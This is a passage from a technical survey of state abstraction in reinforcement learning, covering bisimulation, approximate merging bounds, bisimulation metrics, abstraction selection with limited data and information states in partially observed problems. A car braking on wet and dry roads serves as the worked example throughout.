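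A designer could shrink the model further by also dropping the road's condition, which would leave 400 states and 480,000 table entries. But if the merged states are weighted equally, braking in the abstract MDP works with probability (0.95 + 0.80)/2 = 0.875 on every road.

A car approaches a red light at its lowest speed and must decide how far from the line to start braking. If it starts n units away, it runs the light only if the brakes fail n times in a row. Starting one unit earlier adds one step of delay. The table gives the expected undiscounted total cost of starting two, three or four units away. Starting nearer than two units or farther than four is worse in all three columns.

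| Start braking | Dry road | Wet road | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units away | **2.75** | 14.00 | 6.69 |
| 3 units away | 3.04 | 5.40 | **3.59** |
| 4 units away | 4.00 | **4.48** | 4.07 |

Under the merged model, the best choice is to start braking at three units, which is too early on a dry road and too late on a wet one. On a wet road, the car then runs the light once in 125 approaches, compared with once in 625 if it started braking at four units. The merged model predicts that the car runs the light once in 512 approaches.

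The merged model is wrong even on average. Over equal numbers of wet and dry approaches, a car that starts braking at three units runs the light once in 246 approaches, about twice as often as the model predicts. The model treats each braking attempt as if the road were chosen afresh. In fact the road stays the same between attempts, so a first failure raises the probability that it is wet from 0.5 to 0.8, and the chance of a second failure from 0.125 to 0.17. Reweighting the two roads doesn't help much, because no single plan suits both. At three units from the line, the best action is to brake if the road is wet and to keep going if it is dry, so this merger violates even the weakest of the five criteria.

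The abstract MDP could instead keep a range for each probability. Dean, Givan and Leach (1997), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, group states that behave approximately alike and plan with upper and lower bounds on each probability. At the crossing, braking would work with a probability between 0.80 and 0.95. A planner that assumes the worst case would start braking at four units on every road. This is the best plan on wet roads and adds 1.25 steps of delay on dry ones, which seems acceptable for a model half the size.

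Farther from the crossing, the road's condition matters less. The best plans on the two roads have costs of 2.75 and 4.48, a difference of less than 2, compared with a cost of 300 for running the light. Wet and dry states there still can't be merged under bisimulation, because it requires merged states to be exactly alike, and hardly any two states in a real environment are.

### Approximate merging

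Abel and colleagues relax the criteria by allowing a tolerance ε. In their main version, two states may share a group only if their optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that an agent which plans in the abstract MDP and acts on that plan in the real one loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy, whatever state it starts in. The proof has three steps.

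The first bounds the error in the abstract Q-values. Let D be the largest difference between a true Q-value and the abstract one. The Q-value of a group is an average over states whose true Q-values lie within ε of each other, so averaging adds an error of at most ε. The calculation also uses the abstract values of the next states, which are wrong by at most D, and discounting reduces this to γD. So D ≤ ε + γD, which gives D ≤ ε/(1 − γ). (Abel and colleagues get the same bound by imagining a process that follows the abstract MDP for T steps and then switches to the real one, and letting T grow.)

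The abstract MDP may undervalue the best action by ε/(1 − γ) and overvalue another by the same amount. The agent may then choose an action whose value is up to 2ε/(1 − γ) lower, even if it acts optimally from then on.

But the agent can make a mistake of this size at every step, not just the first. Adding up the discounted losses multiplies the previous figure by 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which gives the result.

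At γ = 0.95 the three bounds are 20ε, 40ε and 800ε. The largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 20, so the third bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.025. For that bound to guarantee a loss of at most 5 per cent of that maximum, the Q-values in each group would have to agree to within 0.00125.

The bound gets much worse if we compare models instead of Q-values. In this version, two states may share a group if their rewards differ by at most ε and their probabilities of reaching each group also differ by at most ε. The differences in probability can add up over as many groups as there are states, and each group can be worth up to 1/(1 − γ). The Q-values of merged states may therefore differ by as much as ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ), and the bound on the loss becomes

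2ε (1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

For the crossing with 800 states and γ = 0.95, this is about 12 million times ε.

Most of this enormous factor comes from comparing the probabilities one by one. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, had already argued for adding up the differences over all groups and limiting the sum. *Environment Shaping in Reinforcement Learning using State Abstraction* (2020) quotes a bound of this kind, in which the error in the Q-values is at most

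ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

where ε_R limits the difference in rewards and ε_T the summed difference in probabilities. The number of states no longer appears. Even so, the bound says nothing useful about merging wet and dry roads. The chance that braking works differs by 0.15 between them, and so does the chance that it fails, so ε_T = 0.30 and the second term alone is 57, almost three times the largest possible value.

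Approximate merging is also harder to compute than exact merging. Suppose braking works with probability 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 on three roads, and we tolerate a difference of 0.05. We can merge the first two roads or the last two, but not all three, and the choice affects which other states can merge. Even-Dar and Mansour prove that finding the smallest approximately equivalent MDP is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Practical methods look for a reasonably small MDP instead.

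### How the bound compares with experiments

Abel and colleagues tested merging states by optimal Q-values in five small problems with γ = 0.95. They merged states greedily in random order, weighted the states in each group equally, and measured the value of the abstract policy in the original problem.

Taxi is the most informative of the five tasks. The agent drives around a grid, picks up a passenger and drops the passenger off at a destination, in an instance with 626 states. Little changed up to ε = 0.02. Between 0.02 and 0.025 the number of states fell with no loss of value, and beyond 0.025 the value dropped sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward, which the agent earns only by reaching a goal. If merging states erases a distinction the agent needs to get there, the agent earns nothing.

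So the agent was still acting optimally at about the point where the theorem no longer guaranteed anything. The theorem covers the worst case, in which every group errs by the full ε and the errors favour the wrong action at every step. In Taxi, most merged states presumably still had the same best action, in which case errors in their values did no harm.

The decline was gradual in a randomly generated MDP with 100 states and 3 actions, where each action led to one of two randomly chosen states with equal probability. At ε = 0 no states merged, because no two had exactly the same Q-values. As ε grew, the number of states and the value of the policy both fell smoothly. Problems like this have many nearly optimal policies, so an agent that loses the best one still has good ones to choose from. Driving is probably more like Taxi, since a car that mistakes a red light for a green one has no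 nearly optimal alternative.

Upworld is a grid 10 cells high and 4 wide in which the agent can move left, right or up and earns its reward at the top. All the cells in a row have the same Q-values, so even ε = 0 reduces the 40 states to 10 without loss, and a wider grid of the same height would also reduce to 10. This doesn't support approximate merging in particular, because the cells in each row also satisfy the conditions for bisimulation. The two remaining problems were a chain of 10 states, where merging caused no loss, and a grid with hidden mines, where it caused very little.

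### Having to solve the problem first

In these experiments, Abel and colleagues merged states by their optimal Q-values, which required solving each problem exactly first. An agent that has already solved a problem has no use for a smaller version of it. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they wanted to show how much merging is possible. Abel's doctoral thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), later set out three requirements for an abstraction: it should preserve nearly optimal behaviour, be efficient to construct, and reduce the time needed for planning or learning. The experiments address only the first.

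One way to merge states is to compare their models, as partition refinement does. Dean and colleagues also do this for the approximate case. Their algorithm takes a description of the problem in terms of variables and a tolerance ε, and it never solves the original problem. The drawback is that comparing models gives a weaker guarantee.

Another approach is to solve small problems and reuse the groupings on large ones. Walsh and colleagues solve a sample of related problems, find which variables matter in each, and keep a variable in the new problem if it mattered in any of them. In their grid example, an agent could learn from a few small instances that the colour and counter don't matter, and then ignore them in an instance where d is a million. The guarantees in the table carry over if the sample is large enough. Walsh and colleagues warn that a small sample can miss a variable. If every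 sampled car braked equally well on wet and dry roads, for example, the method would discard the road's condition, and a car with worn tyres would then brake too late on a wet road.

Jong and Stone protect the agent against such mistakes. They too learn from solved problems which variables are irrelevant, but they give the agent an extra action instead of merging the states outright. This action temporarily hands control to a simpler policy that ignores those variables. If ignoring them does harm in some part of the new problem, the agent learns that the extra action earns little reward there and stops using it. In their 500-state version of Taxi, the method detected that the passenger's destination doesn't matter until the passenger is in the car. This took 25 separate runs of Q-learning of about 75,000 steps each, which is worthwhile only if the agent will face many similar problems.

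### Bisimulation metrics

A fixed tolerance treats two states as either mergeable or not. A bisimulation metric, which Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup introduced in 2004, measures how different they are. The distance between states s and t is

d(s, t) = max over a of { |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) }

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move between states to turn one distribution into another. The formula defines d in terms of itself, as the Bellman equation does for the value function, so d can be computed the same way, by starting with d = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. Bisimilar states end up at distance 0, and the optimal values of any two states differ by at most the distance between them.

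Suppose again that the car is at its lowest speed before a red light, with γ = 0.95. Delay is ignored, and the episode ends when the car stops or enters the crossing. One unit from the line, braking has an expected penalty of 15 on a dry road and 60 on a wet one. The other actions have a penalty of 300 on either road, so the distance between the wet and dry states is 45.

Two units from the line, braking has no immediate cost on either road. The car stops with probability 0.95 in the dry and 0.80 in the wet, and otherwise rolls on. To turn the dry distribution into the wet one, we match the 0.05 that rolls on in the dry with an equal part of the 0.20 in the wet, across a distance of 45. The remaining 0.15 has to move from "stopped" to "one unit away in the wet". The distance between those two states is 300, because a car in the second could drive straight on. The total is 0.05 × 45 + 0.15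 × 300 = 47.25, or 44.9 after discounting.

The optimal values of the two states differ by only 10.7. The metric overstates this difference about fourfold because it compares the states under every action, including driving through a red light, which no good policy would do.

The metric improves on comparing transition probabilities group by group because it also accounts for how similar the groups are. If two states lead with certainty to different but nearly identical groups, their transition probabilities differ as much as possible, yet the metric puts the states close together. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* similarly finds that bisimulation in this broader sense allows every merger that the model-based criterion allows and some that it does not, so it can produce coarser groupings. The paper also gives the first bounds on the loss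 of a policy planned on such groupings, and shows that the loss depends on how the agent translates the abstract policy back into the original problem.

Suppose each group has a representative state whose rewards and transitions are used for the whole group, and let σ be the largest distance, under a bisimulation metric, from any state to its representative. Earlier work bounded the error in the optimal values by 2σ/(1 − γ). Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, halve this to σ/(1 − γ). They extend the metric to compare states in two different MDPs and prove that it still obeys the triangle inequality. They then measure the distance from each state in the original problem to the same state in the merged one. If the largest such distance is x, the triangle inequality gives x ≤ σ + γx, and the bound follows. The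 first step of Abel and colleagues' proof uses the same argument.

The gain is larger for the error that merging introduces into the distances, where the bound at γ = 0.95 falls from 118σ to 40σ. Tao and colleagues checked both kinds of bound on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, in which half of the states took on the rewards and transitions of their representatives. The new bounds were much closer to the true errors for every γ they tried. As Tao and colleagues point out, the new bounds still grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so they are least useful for agents that plan far ahead.

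*A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025), a longer version of this work, also drops the requirement that the same action have similar effects in both states. Each action in one state only needs a close counterpart in the other. For example, turning left at a junction corresponds to turning right at its mirror image. This change tightened the bounds further in the paper's tests at γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

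Another way to get smaller distances is to count only the actions that the agent's policy takes. Tao and colleagues show that their results also hold for this version. In the braking example, if the policy is always to brake, the distance between "stopped" and "one unit away in the wet" falls from 300 to 60. The distance between the wet and dry states two units from the line falls from 44.9 to 10.7, which equals the difference in their values. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to grouping, weighting differences between states by how often a policy visits them. In one of its examples, an endless chain of states can be merged into a single state if the policy always moves right. Such a grouping is reliable only for the policy that produced it, so an agent that plans with it and adopts a different policy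 may need to group the states again.

Computing these distances exactly is feasible only for small problems. Even the 800-state crossing has about 320,000 pairs of states, and each sweep requires a Wasserstein calculation for every action and every pair. For larger problems, as *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) notes, researchers train neural networks to approximate the distances.

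All the losses in this section are approximation errors, which remain however much data the agent collects. An agent with few observations also makes errors in estimating its model, so it may do better with coarser groups than these bounds suggest. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) addresses how to choose the grouping when data are limited.

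## How fine the abstraction should be when data are limited

Coarse groups help when data are scarce because each group has more records. Guarantees such as the loss bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)² do not reflect this benefit because they assume the agent knows the merged model exactly.

### Merged and separate estimates

Suppose the car has records of n braking attempts on wet roads and n on dry ones. The agent can estimate the probability that braking works separately for each type of road. An estimate of a probability p from n records has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/n. This is 0.16/n on wet roads, where p = 0.80, and 0.0475/n on dry ones, where p = 0.95. The average of the two errors is 0.10375/n.

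The agent can also pool all 2n records into a single estimate for both roads. Pooling halves the squared error due to chance, called the estimation error, to 0.051875/n. But the pooled estimate approaches 0.875, which is off by 0.075 on each road. This adds an approximation error of 0.075² = 0.005625, however many records the agent collects. The total is 0.051875/n + 0.005625. The table gives the square roots of the two totals.

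| Records of each kind | Separate estimates | One merged estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.144 | **0.126** |
| 9 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 30 | **0.059** | 0.086 |
| 100 | **0.032** | 0.078 |

Merging gives better results only up to about nine records of each kind. This break-even point depends strongly on how much the roads differ. If braking worked 92 per cent of the time on wet roads instead of 80, the break-even point would be about 135 records.

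A smaller squared error doesn't guarantee a better decision, though. Suppose the agent plans as if its estimates were exact. If it has five wet records, there is a 33 per cent chance that braking worked all five times. If it did, the agent concludes that the brakes never fail in the wet, starts braking one unit from the line, and runs the light one time in five. Even with 30 dry records, there is a 21 per cent chance that they include no failure.

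With the earlier penalties (1 per step of delay, 300 for running the light), an agent with 30 records of each kind incurs an average penalty of 5.4 per approach with separate estimates and 4.4 with a merged one. With unlimited records, the averages are 3.6 and 4.2. Merging gives the lower average until the agent has a little over fifty records of each kind, because mistaking "no failures yet" for "never fails" leads to such large penalties.

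Starre's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Lost in abstraction*, found a similar benefit in simulated planning problems with hidden states. With the same number of simulations, abstract models sometimes performed better than the full model, even when they discarded relevant information, because they pooled samples that the full model kept apart. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* points out that when there are fewer groups, fewer of them are barely visited by the time the agent meets new situations. Planning over a shorter horizon also helps prevent the agent from drawing strong conclusions from a few records.

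### A test for choosing between two groupings

We used the true probabilities to find the break-even point, but an agent that has to estimate these probabilities can't do the same. Jiang and colleagues give a method that needs only the records.

They start with a bound on the loss from planning with a given grouping. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ)² × (Appr + Estm)

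where

Appr = ε_R + γ R_max ε_T / (2(1 − γ))

Estm = R_max/(1 − γ) × √( ln(2GA/δ) / (2n) )

Here R_max is the largest reward, G is the number of groups, A is the number of actions, and n is the number of records for the group-action pair with the fewest. ε_R is the largest difference in reward between a state and the average of its group, and ε_T is the largest such difference in summed transition probabilities.

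For the merger of wet and dry roads, ε_T is 0.15, since the chances that braking works and that it fails each differ from the average by 0.075. If we rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and set γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, Appr is about 1.5. The 800-group model, which keeps wet and dry apart, has Appr = 0 but half as many records per group. The bounds for the two models cross at about 100 records for every group and action. At that point both bounds allow a loss of about 3,800, but the total reward cannot exceed 20, so they are useful only for ranking the groupings.

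The agent can't calculate Appr, however, because that requires an accurate model of the ungrouped states. It might instead evaluate each candidate's policy on a second set of records, but it could use only sequences in which the recorded actions match the policy's. If the car chose at random among three actions, a 20-step sequence would match with a probability of one in 3.5 billion.

Jiang and colleagues' algorithm avoids both problems by comparing the two groupings with each other. One grouping must refine the other, meaning it can split the coarse groups but never combine states from different ones.

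1. Fit the coarse model to the records and compute its optimal Q-values.
2. For each fine group and action, take the matching records and average the reward plus γ times the coarse model's value for the next state.
3. Find the largest difference between these averages and the coarse model's own Q-values.
4. If it is at least twice Estm for the fine grouping (calculated with δ/3 in place of δ), use the fine grouping. Otherwise use the coarse one.

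If merging does no harm, the averages in step 2 differ from the coarse Q-values only by chance, and the agent keeps the coarse model. Otherwise, Estm eventually shrinks below the difference and the agent switches.

The guarantee assumes that the set of records is fixed in advance, that the records are independent draws which can include any state and action, and that the agent plans as if its estimated model were exact. Neither grouping has to be exact. Earlier guarantees for this kind of test required one perfect candidate and unlimited data. Under these assumptions, the loss of the chosen grouping is at most 2/(1 − γ)² times the smaller of

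Appr(fine) + (3 − γ)/(1 − γ) × Estm(fine)

(3 − γ)/(1 − γ) × Appr(coarse) + (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) × Estm(coarse)

At γ = 0.95 the multipliers are 41 and 39, so the agent's performance is only within a factor of about 40 of what it would be if it had known the better grouping in advance.

In the crossing example, the test would switch very late. One unit from a red light, braking has an expected penalty of 60 on a wet road, while the merged model predicts 37.5, so the difference in step 3 is about 22.5. But Estm allows for values that range over 300/(1 − γ) = 6,000, and the threshold falls below 22.5 only after about 1.8 million records for every group and action. A designer who knew that values at the crossing vary by only about 300 could use a threshold 20 times lower, and the test would switch after about 4,500 records. The test seems to me sound in practice only with a threshold fitted to the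 problem.

For a longer list of candidates, each a refinement of the one before, the agent starts with the coarsest and compares the winner so far with each later candidate in turn. Jiang and colleagues could extend their proof only to comparisons made in this order, from coarse to fine.

### Why no method can choose cheaply from an arbitrary list

A designer often has candidate groupings that do not refine one another, such as one that ignores the weather and another that ignores the pedestrians. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles* that, without further assumptions, choosing among arbitrary groupings requires a number of samples that grows essentially in proportion to the number of candidates, even if one of them is an exact bisimulation.

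The proof uses a branching road. The agent turns left or right at each of 20 junctions and arrives at one of 2²⁰, or about a million, end points, only one of which has a reward. The list contains one candidate grouping for each end point. At each level, that candidate puts the junction on the way to its end point in one group and all the other junctions in another, so it has about 40 groups in total.

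The list always includes an exact bisimulation, the candidate for the end point with the reward. An agent that knew which candidate this was could go straight to the reward. But the list has a candidate for every end point, so it contains no information about where the reward is. The agent has to try most of the million end points, as it would without the list.

Refinement alone doesn't remove the difficulty if the agent must also collect its own data. Modi and colleagues consider two candidate abstractions, one that treats all the end points alike and one that separates them. Either every end point gives a reward half the time, in which case the coarse grouping is right, or one end point gives it slightly more often. The agent can't distinguish these cases without trying all the end points many times, which is the work the coarse grouping was supposed to save. Jiang and colleagues' test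 avoids this problem because it uses a fixed set of records and doesn't have to collect data.

Modi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent knows the best achievable value. The agent can then try the groupings from coarse to fine and stop when its policy comes close enough to that value. The assumption is strong, because a car on an unfamiliar road, for example, is unlikely to know the best value it could achieve.

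### Records that are not independent

Jiang and colleagues assume that records are independent, but a car's records aren't independent if it treats wet and dry roads as the same state. After one braking failure, another is more likely, because the road is probably wet. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that this dependence undermines most guarantees for agents that learn a model while observing only groups of states.

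Their example has four states and one action. States 1 and 2 form group A, state 3 is group B and state 4 is group C. State 1 leads to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4, while state 2 leads to B with probability 0.4 and to C with probability 0.6. B always leads back to state 1, and C to state 2.

An agent starts in state 1, sees only which group it is in, and records which group it enters each time it leaves A. The first record is B with probability 0.6. The second is B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the records were independent, both would be B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The true probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because after a first move to B the agent returns to state 1, where the probability of moving to B is again 0.6.

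This can't happen with an exact bisimulation, only with approximate groupings, which are the ones that agents use in practice.

Starre and colleagues restored the guarantees by comparing each record with the average outcome in the agent's true state. Each braking attempt counts as 1 if it worked and 0 if it failed, minus the probability of success, which is 0.80 on a wet road and 0.95 on a dry one. Whatever happened before, this difference is zero on average. The differences therefore form a martingale difference sequence, and Azuma's inequality limits how far their sum is likely to be from zero, much as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent records.

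The estimated probability therefore approaches an average of 0.80 and 0.95, weighted by how often the car braked on each road. After a rainy month it will be close to 0.80. This is acceptable because the bounds on the loss from approximate merging hold for any weights within a group. In the version Starre and colleagues prove, the repair needs about four times as many records for the same accuracy.

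They then apply the result to R-MAX, an algorithm from 2002 in which the agent assumes the largest possible reward for any action it has not yet tried often enough, and so goes and tries it. When R-MAX sees only groups, the number of steps it needs grows with the number of groups instead of the number of states. The price is a penalty of three times

T η_R + T(T − 1)/2 × η_T × (number of groups)

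where η_R and η_T are the largest differences in reward and in the probability of reaching any one group between merged states, and T is roughly how many steps the best policy needs to approach its long-run performance. For wet and dry roads merged into 400 groups, with T = 20, the penalty is over 34,000, while 20 rewards between 0 and 1 add up to at most 20. So we now know that such an agent learns an accurate model of its groups, but the guarantee on its driving is empty unless the merged states are almost identical.

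### What a wrong abstraction costs an optimistic learner

Later algorithms use a milder form of R-MAX's optimism, adding a bonus to each action's estimated value that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, analyze such an agent when it sees only groups, an approach they call abstract optimism.

They measure regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy while it learns. Over K episodes of H steps, with X groups and A actions, the regret of a standard optimistic algorithm is at most of order

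ε_rep K + H √(XAHK)

with ε_rep = H η_R + ½ H² η_P

where η_P is the largest difference between merged states in their summed probabilities of reaching each group. The formula leaves out constants, logarithms and a term that matters only early on.

The second term is the loss from learning. It grows with the square root of K, so the loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The first term is the loss from using the wrong abstraction, which the agent incurs in every episode for as long as it keeps the grouping. The agent doesn't need to know ε_rep to get this guarantee. Kandemir and Çelikok also prove that in the worst case no agent that acts on the groups alone can avoid such a loss from the abstraction.

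With H = 20, merging wet and dry roads gives η_P = 0.30 and a loss bound of at least 60 per episode, which again exceeds the total reward. The actual loss is far lower. In the braking calculation above, an agent with unlimited records lost 0.6 per approach by merging, or 0.002 if the penalty for running the light is scaled to 1.

An agent that chooses its own grouping of states can also go wrong by preferring the one that best predicts the next group, because this prediction is often easier when the grouping is coarse. If every state were in a single group, the prediction would always be right. Kandemir and Çelikok construct a problem in which a grouping that merges states with different best actions scores higher than the correct one. An agent that acts on this grouping never collects evidence against it, so its regret grows in proportion to K.

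Their remedy is to make all the candidates predict the same quantity, the reward plus the value of the next state. They do this with an existing algorithm, GOLF, which keeps every value function that fits the records and acts on the most optimistic one. The number of episodes it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

This result is consistent with that of Modi and colleagues because it relies on an extra assumption, that the environment draws each detailed state afresh with probabilities that depend only on the state's group. The assumption fails on the branching road, where the next junction depends on exactly which junction the agent is at. It also fails for the shopfronts on a real street, which follow one another in a fixed order. A designer who wants to choose among many groupings with little data has to check whether the problem meets some assumption of this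 kind.

### Information kept against value lost

All of these methods choose from a list of groupings drawn up in advance. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* instead generates groupings of any fineness, using rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that calculates how little information a code can keep for a given loss of quality.

For an agent, the information is what the group reveals about the state and action, measured in bits, and the loss of quality is a bisimulation distance between the original state and action and the pair that stands in for them. The method minimises

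(bits kept about the state) + λ (bits kept about the action) + β (average distance)

The groups become finer as β increases, and λ sets the weight of a bit of information about the action relative to a bit about the state.

If wet and dry roads are equally common, storing the road's condition takes one bit. One unit from a red light, dropping that bit puts the expected penalty for braking off by 22.5. Far from the crossing, dropping it changes very little. For a suitable β, the method therefore keeps the road's condition near the crossing and largely discards it farther away, which neither the 800-group nor the 400-group model does. The groups can also be soft, so that a state belongs to several with different probabilities.

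The paper proves that the error in the agent's values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of a learning error and an abstraction error. The learning error measures how far the current values are from solving the abstract problem. While it is the larger of the two, a finer grouping would help little, so the agent starts with a coarse grouping and refines it by increasing β once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error.

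The paper tests this rule on three small problems: Four Rooms, a navigation task; Taxi; and DoorKey, in which the agent must fetch a key to open a door. The table shows the share of state-action pairs that each method still distinguishes. For the adaptive method, this share uses the effective number of pairs, which is 2 to the power of the number of bits kept, at the point when its policy first becomes optimal. A homomorphism is a bisimulation that can also match different actions in different states, as with the mirror-image junctions.

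| Problem | Bisimulation | Homomorphism | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey | 100% | 20% | 13% |

In Taxi, most of the saving comes from actions, because picking up and dropping off matter in only a few places. The coarsest groupings failed there, which fits the sharp drop that Abel and colleagues found in the same task. In a fourth problem, an agent keeps a ring of up to seven computers running by rebooting those that fail. As the ring grew, the agent needed a smaller share of the information to perform within 1 per cent of the best, and its groups mostly reflected local patterns of failure.

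These experiments limit the agent's computation, not its data. The agent plans with a known model, and the learning error measures how incomplete that planning is. An agent with few records would also have to estimate the bisimulation distances from them before deciding what to merge. The paper suggests estimating both errors from samples as a next step.

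## Merging repeated situations in histories, search trees and games

So far, every grouping has been a function of a state that the agent can see. If part of the state is hidden, for example by a parked van, the agent has to group its histories instead. Programs that search ahead have a similar problem when different sequences of moves lead to the same position. Poker programs have it too, because billions of hands differ in ways that hardly matter.

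### Summaries of a history

Suppose the van hides part of the kerb. In each step, a pedestrian arrives behind it with probability 0.1 if nobody is there, and leaves with probability 0.3 if someone is. One step after seeing the spot empty, the car should put the probability of a hidden pedestrian at 0.1. After two steps the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16, after three it is 0.196, and it then approaches 0.25. This belief depends only on what the car last saw behind the van and how long ago, so two cars with otherwise different histories can treat the hidden kerb the same way if they agree on those two facts.

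Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, state in general what a summary has to do. They call it an information state if it meets two conditions for every action:

- it predicts the expected reward as well as the whole history does;
- it predicts its own next value as well as the whole history does.

These are the conditions for bisimulation, applied to histories instead of states. An agent that plans with such a summary does as well as one that plans with its full history. The proof works backwards from the last step, after which all values are zero. If the summary gives the right values at one step, the two conditions ensure that it gives the right values at the step before.

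The belief state always meets both conditions, but the agent can compute it only if it knows the transition probabilities. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) points out that an agent still learning those probabilities therefore can't use it. Simpler summaries sometimes avoid the problem. In one example from Subramanian and colleagues, an agent runs a machine that wears out, and can pay to inspect it. The machine's condition at the last inspection and the time since then form an information state, which the agent can track without knowing how fast machines wear out. The same holds for the car and the van. The car can stop counting after eight steps, because by then its belief is within 0.013 of 0.25 whatever it last saw. That leaves 16 situations, since there are two possible views and eight counts.

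Neither condition requires the summary to predict what the agent will see next. At the crossing, the five variables other than the background meet both conditions, although they don't predict which shopfront comes into view. If a designer also requires the summary to predict the next image, the summary is still valid but has to keep track of the shopfronts.

Even with a known model, planning with beliefs is hard. In *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note that finding even an approximately optimal policy is PSPACE-hard. They study an alternative that takes less computation, in which the agent estimates the state from its history and acts as if the estimate were correct. They bound the loss by a sum over the remaining steps that grows with the expected error of the estimate, so the method works well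 when the estimate is always close to the true state.

Treating the most likely state as certain works badly behind the van. With a belief of 0.25 that a pedestrian is there, the car assumes nobody is and drives on. If every hidden pedestrian steps out, the expected penalty is 0.25 × 300 = 75. Slowing down to look might delay the car by only two steps, but an agent that is certain nobody is there has no reason to look. Bozkurt and colleagues give the same warning about any problem in which the agent can give up some reward to observe the state.

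### Summaries that are only roughly right

If a summary meets the two conditions only approximately, the loss from planning with it is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (ε + γ δ S/2)

Here ε is the largest error in the predicted reward, δ is the largest summed error in the probabilities of the next summary, and S is the difference between the highest and lowest values in the agent's own plan. Subramanian and colleagues prove the bound for several ways of measuring the error in probabilities, and *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) tightens it.

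When a car's state leaves out whether the road is wet, the reward error is 22.5 and the summed probability error is 0.15. Values at the crossing vary by about 300, so at γ = 0.95 the bound on the loss is 40 × (22.5 + 21.4), or about 1,750. Using the full possible range of 6,000 instead raises the bound to 18,000. The actual loss was 0.6 per approach.

An agent in an ordinary MDP never needs a random policy or one that changes with time, but an agent using a summary that fails the conditions may need either. Sinha and Mahajan describe an endless row of cells in which one of two actions earns 1 and moves the agent to the right, while the other loses 1 and sends it back to the start. The right action varies from cell to cell, and the agent sees only one of two colours, which isn't enough to tell it which action to take. An agent that counts its steps can earn 1 every time, for a discounted total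 of 10 at γ = 0.9. One that always takes the same action when it sees the same colour can earn at most 4.02. In another of their examples, the agent sees nothing, and the best fixed rule is to choose at random, taking one of the actions about 39 per cent of the time.

### The game of hot and cold

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Nasehatul Mustakim and Lucas Lehnert, applies these ideas to a children's game. The agent searches for a goal on an infinite grid by moving up, down, left or right. It never sees its position and learns only whether each move took it closer to the goal ("warm") or farther away ("cold").

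There are infinitely many positions and infinitely many histories, but the agent only needs to know in which of eight directions to move. We can take these as the four straight directions and the four diagonals. Suppose the goal is three cells to the right and two down:

1. The agent moves right and then down. Both moves are warm, so the goal is down and to the right.
2. It keeps moving right. Two moves are warm and the third is cold, so it has just passed the goal's column.
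3. It steps back to the left. The goal is now straight down, and one more move reaches it.

This takes seven moves, and the shortest path takes five. If the goal were 300 cells to the right and 200 down, the same rule would take 502 moves instead of 500. The rule would work even if the agent had never been that far from a goal.

Mustakim and Lehnert tested a cruder summary, the last k moves and their warm or cold results. They computed the best actions for every such sequence that can occur when the agent starts within three cells of the goal, then started the agent 50 cells away. Four steps of memory worked best. With one or two, the agent often chose the wrong direction. With more than four, it often encountered sequences that never occur near the goal, and then it chose at random. There are up to 8ᵏ sequences of k steps, so going from four to six raises the maximum from about 4,000 to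 262,000. When the agent started farther away, it made more mistakes, roughly in proportion to the length of the journey.

Their main theorem bounds the loss when an agent plans in a small task and then acts in a larger one. At most, the loss is 1/(1 − γ) times the following sum, added up once for the best policy and once for the agent's own:

reward error + (γ/2) × V_max × transition error

V_max is the largest possible value. The errors come from the merging and from any difference between the abstract models of the small and large tasks. Both are weighted by how often the agent meets them in the large task. The number of underlying positions doesn't appear in the bound, so the bound can be small even in an infinite world, provided the groups behave the same way at both scales.

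In hot and cold, the chance that a move to the right reaches the goal changes with the size of the task. It is one in three if the agent starts three cells to the left of the goal, but one in 50 if it starts 50 cells away. At γ = 0.95, with rewards between 0 and 1, this difference alone puts the bound above 200, while no policy can earn more than 20. The agent still succeeds because the best action in each group is the same at both scales. The theorem therefore gives a sufficient condition for moving to larger tasks, but it doesn't explain the agent's success in the paper's leading example.

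### The same position by different routes

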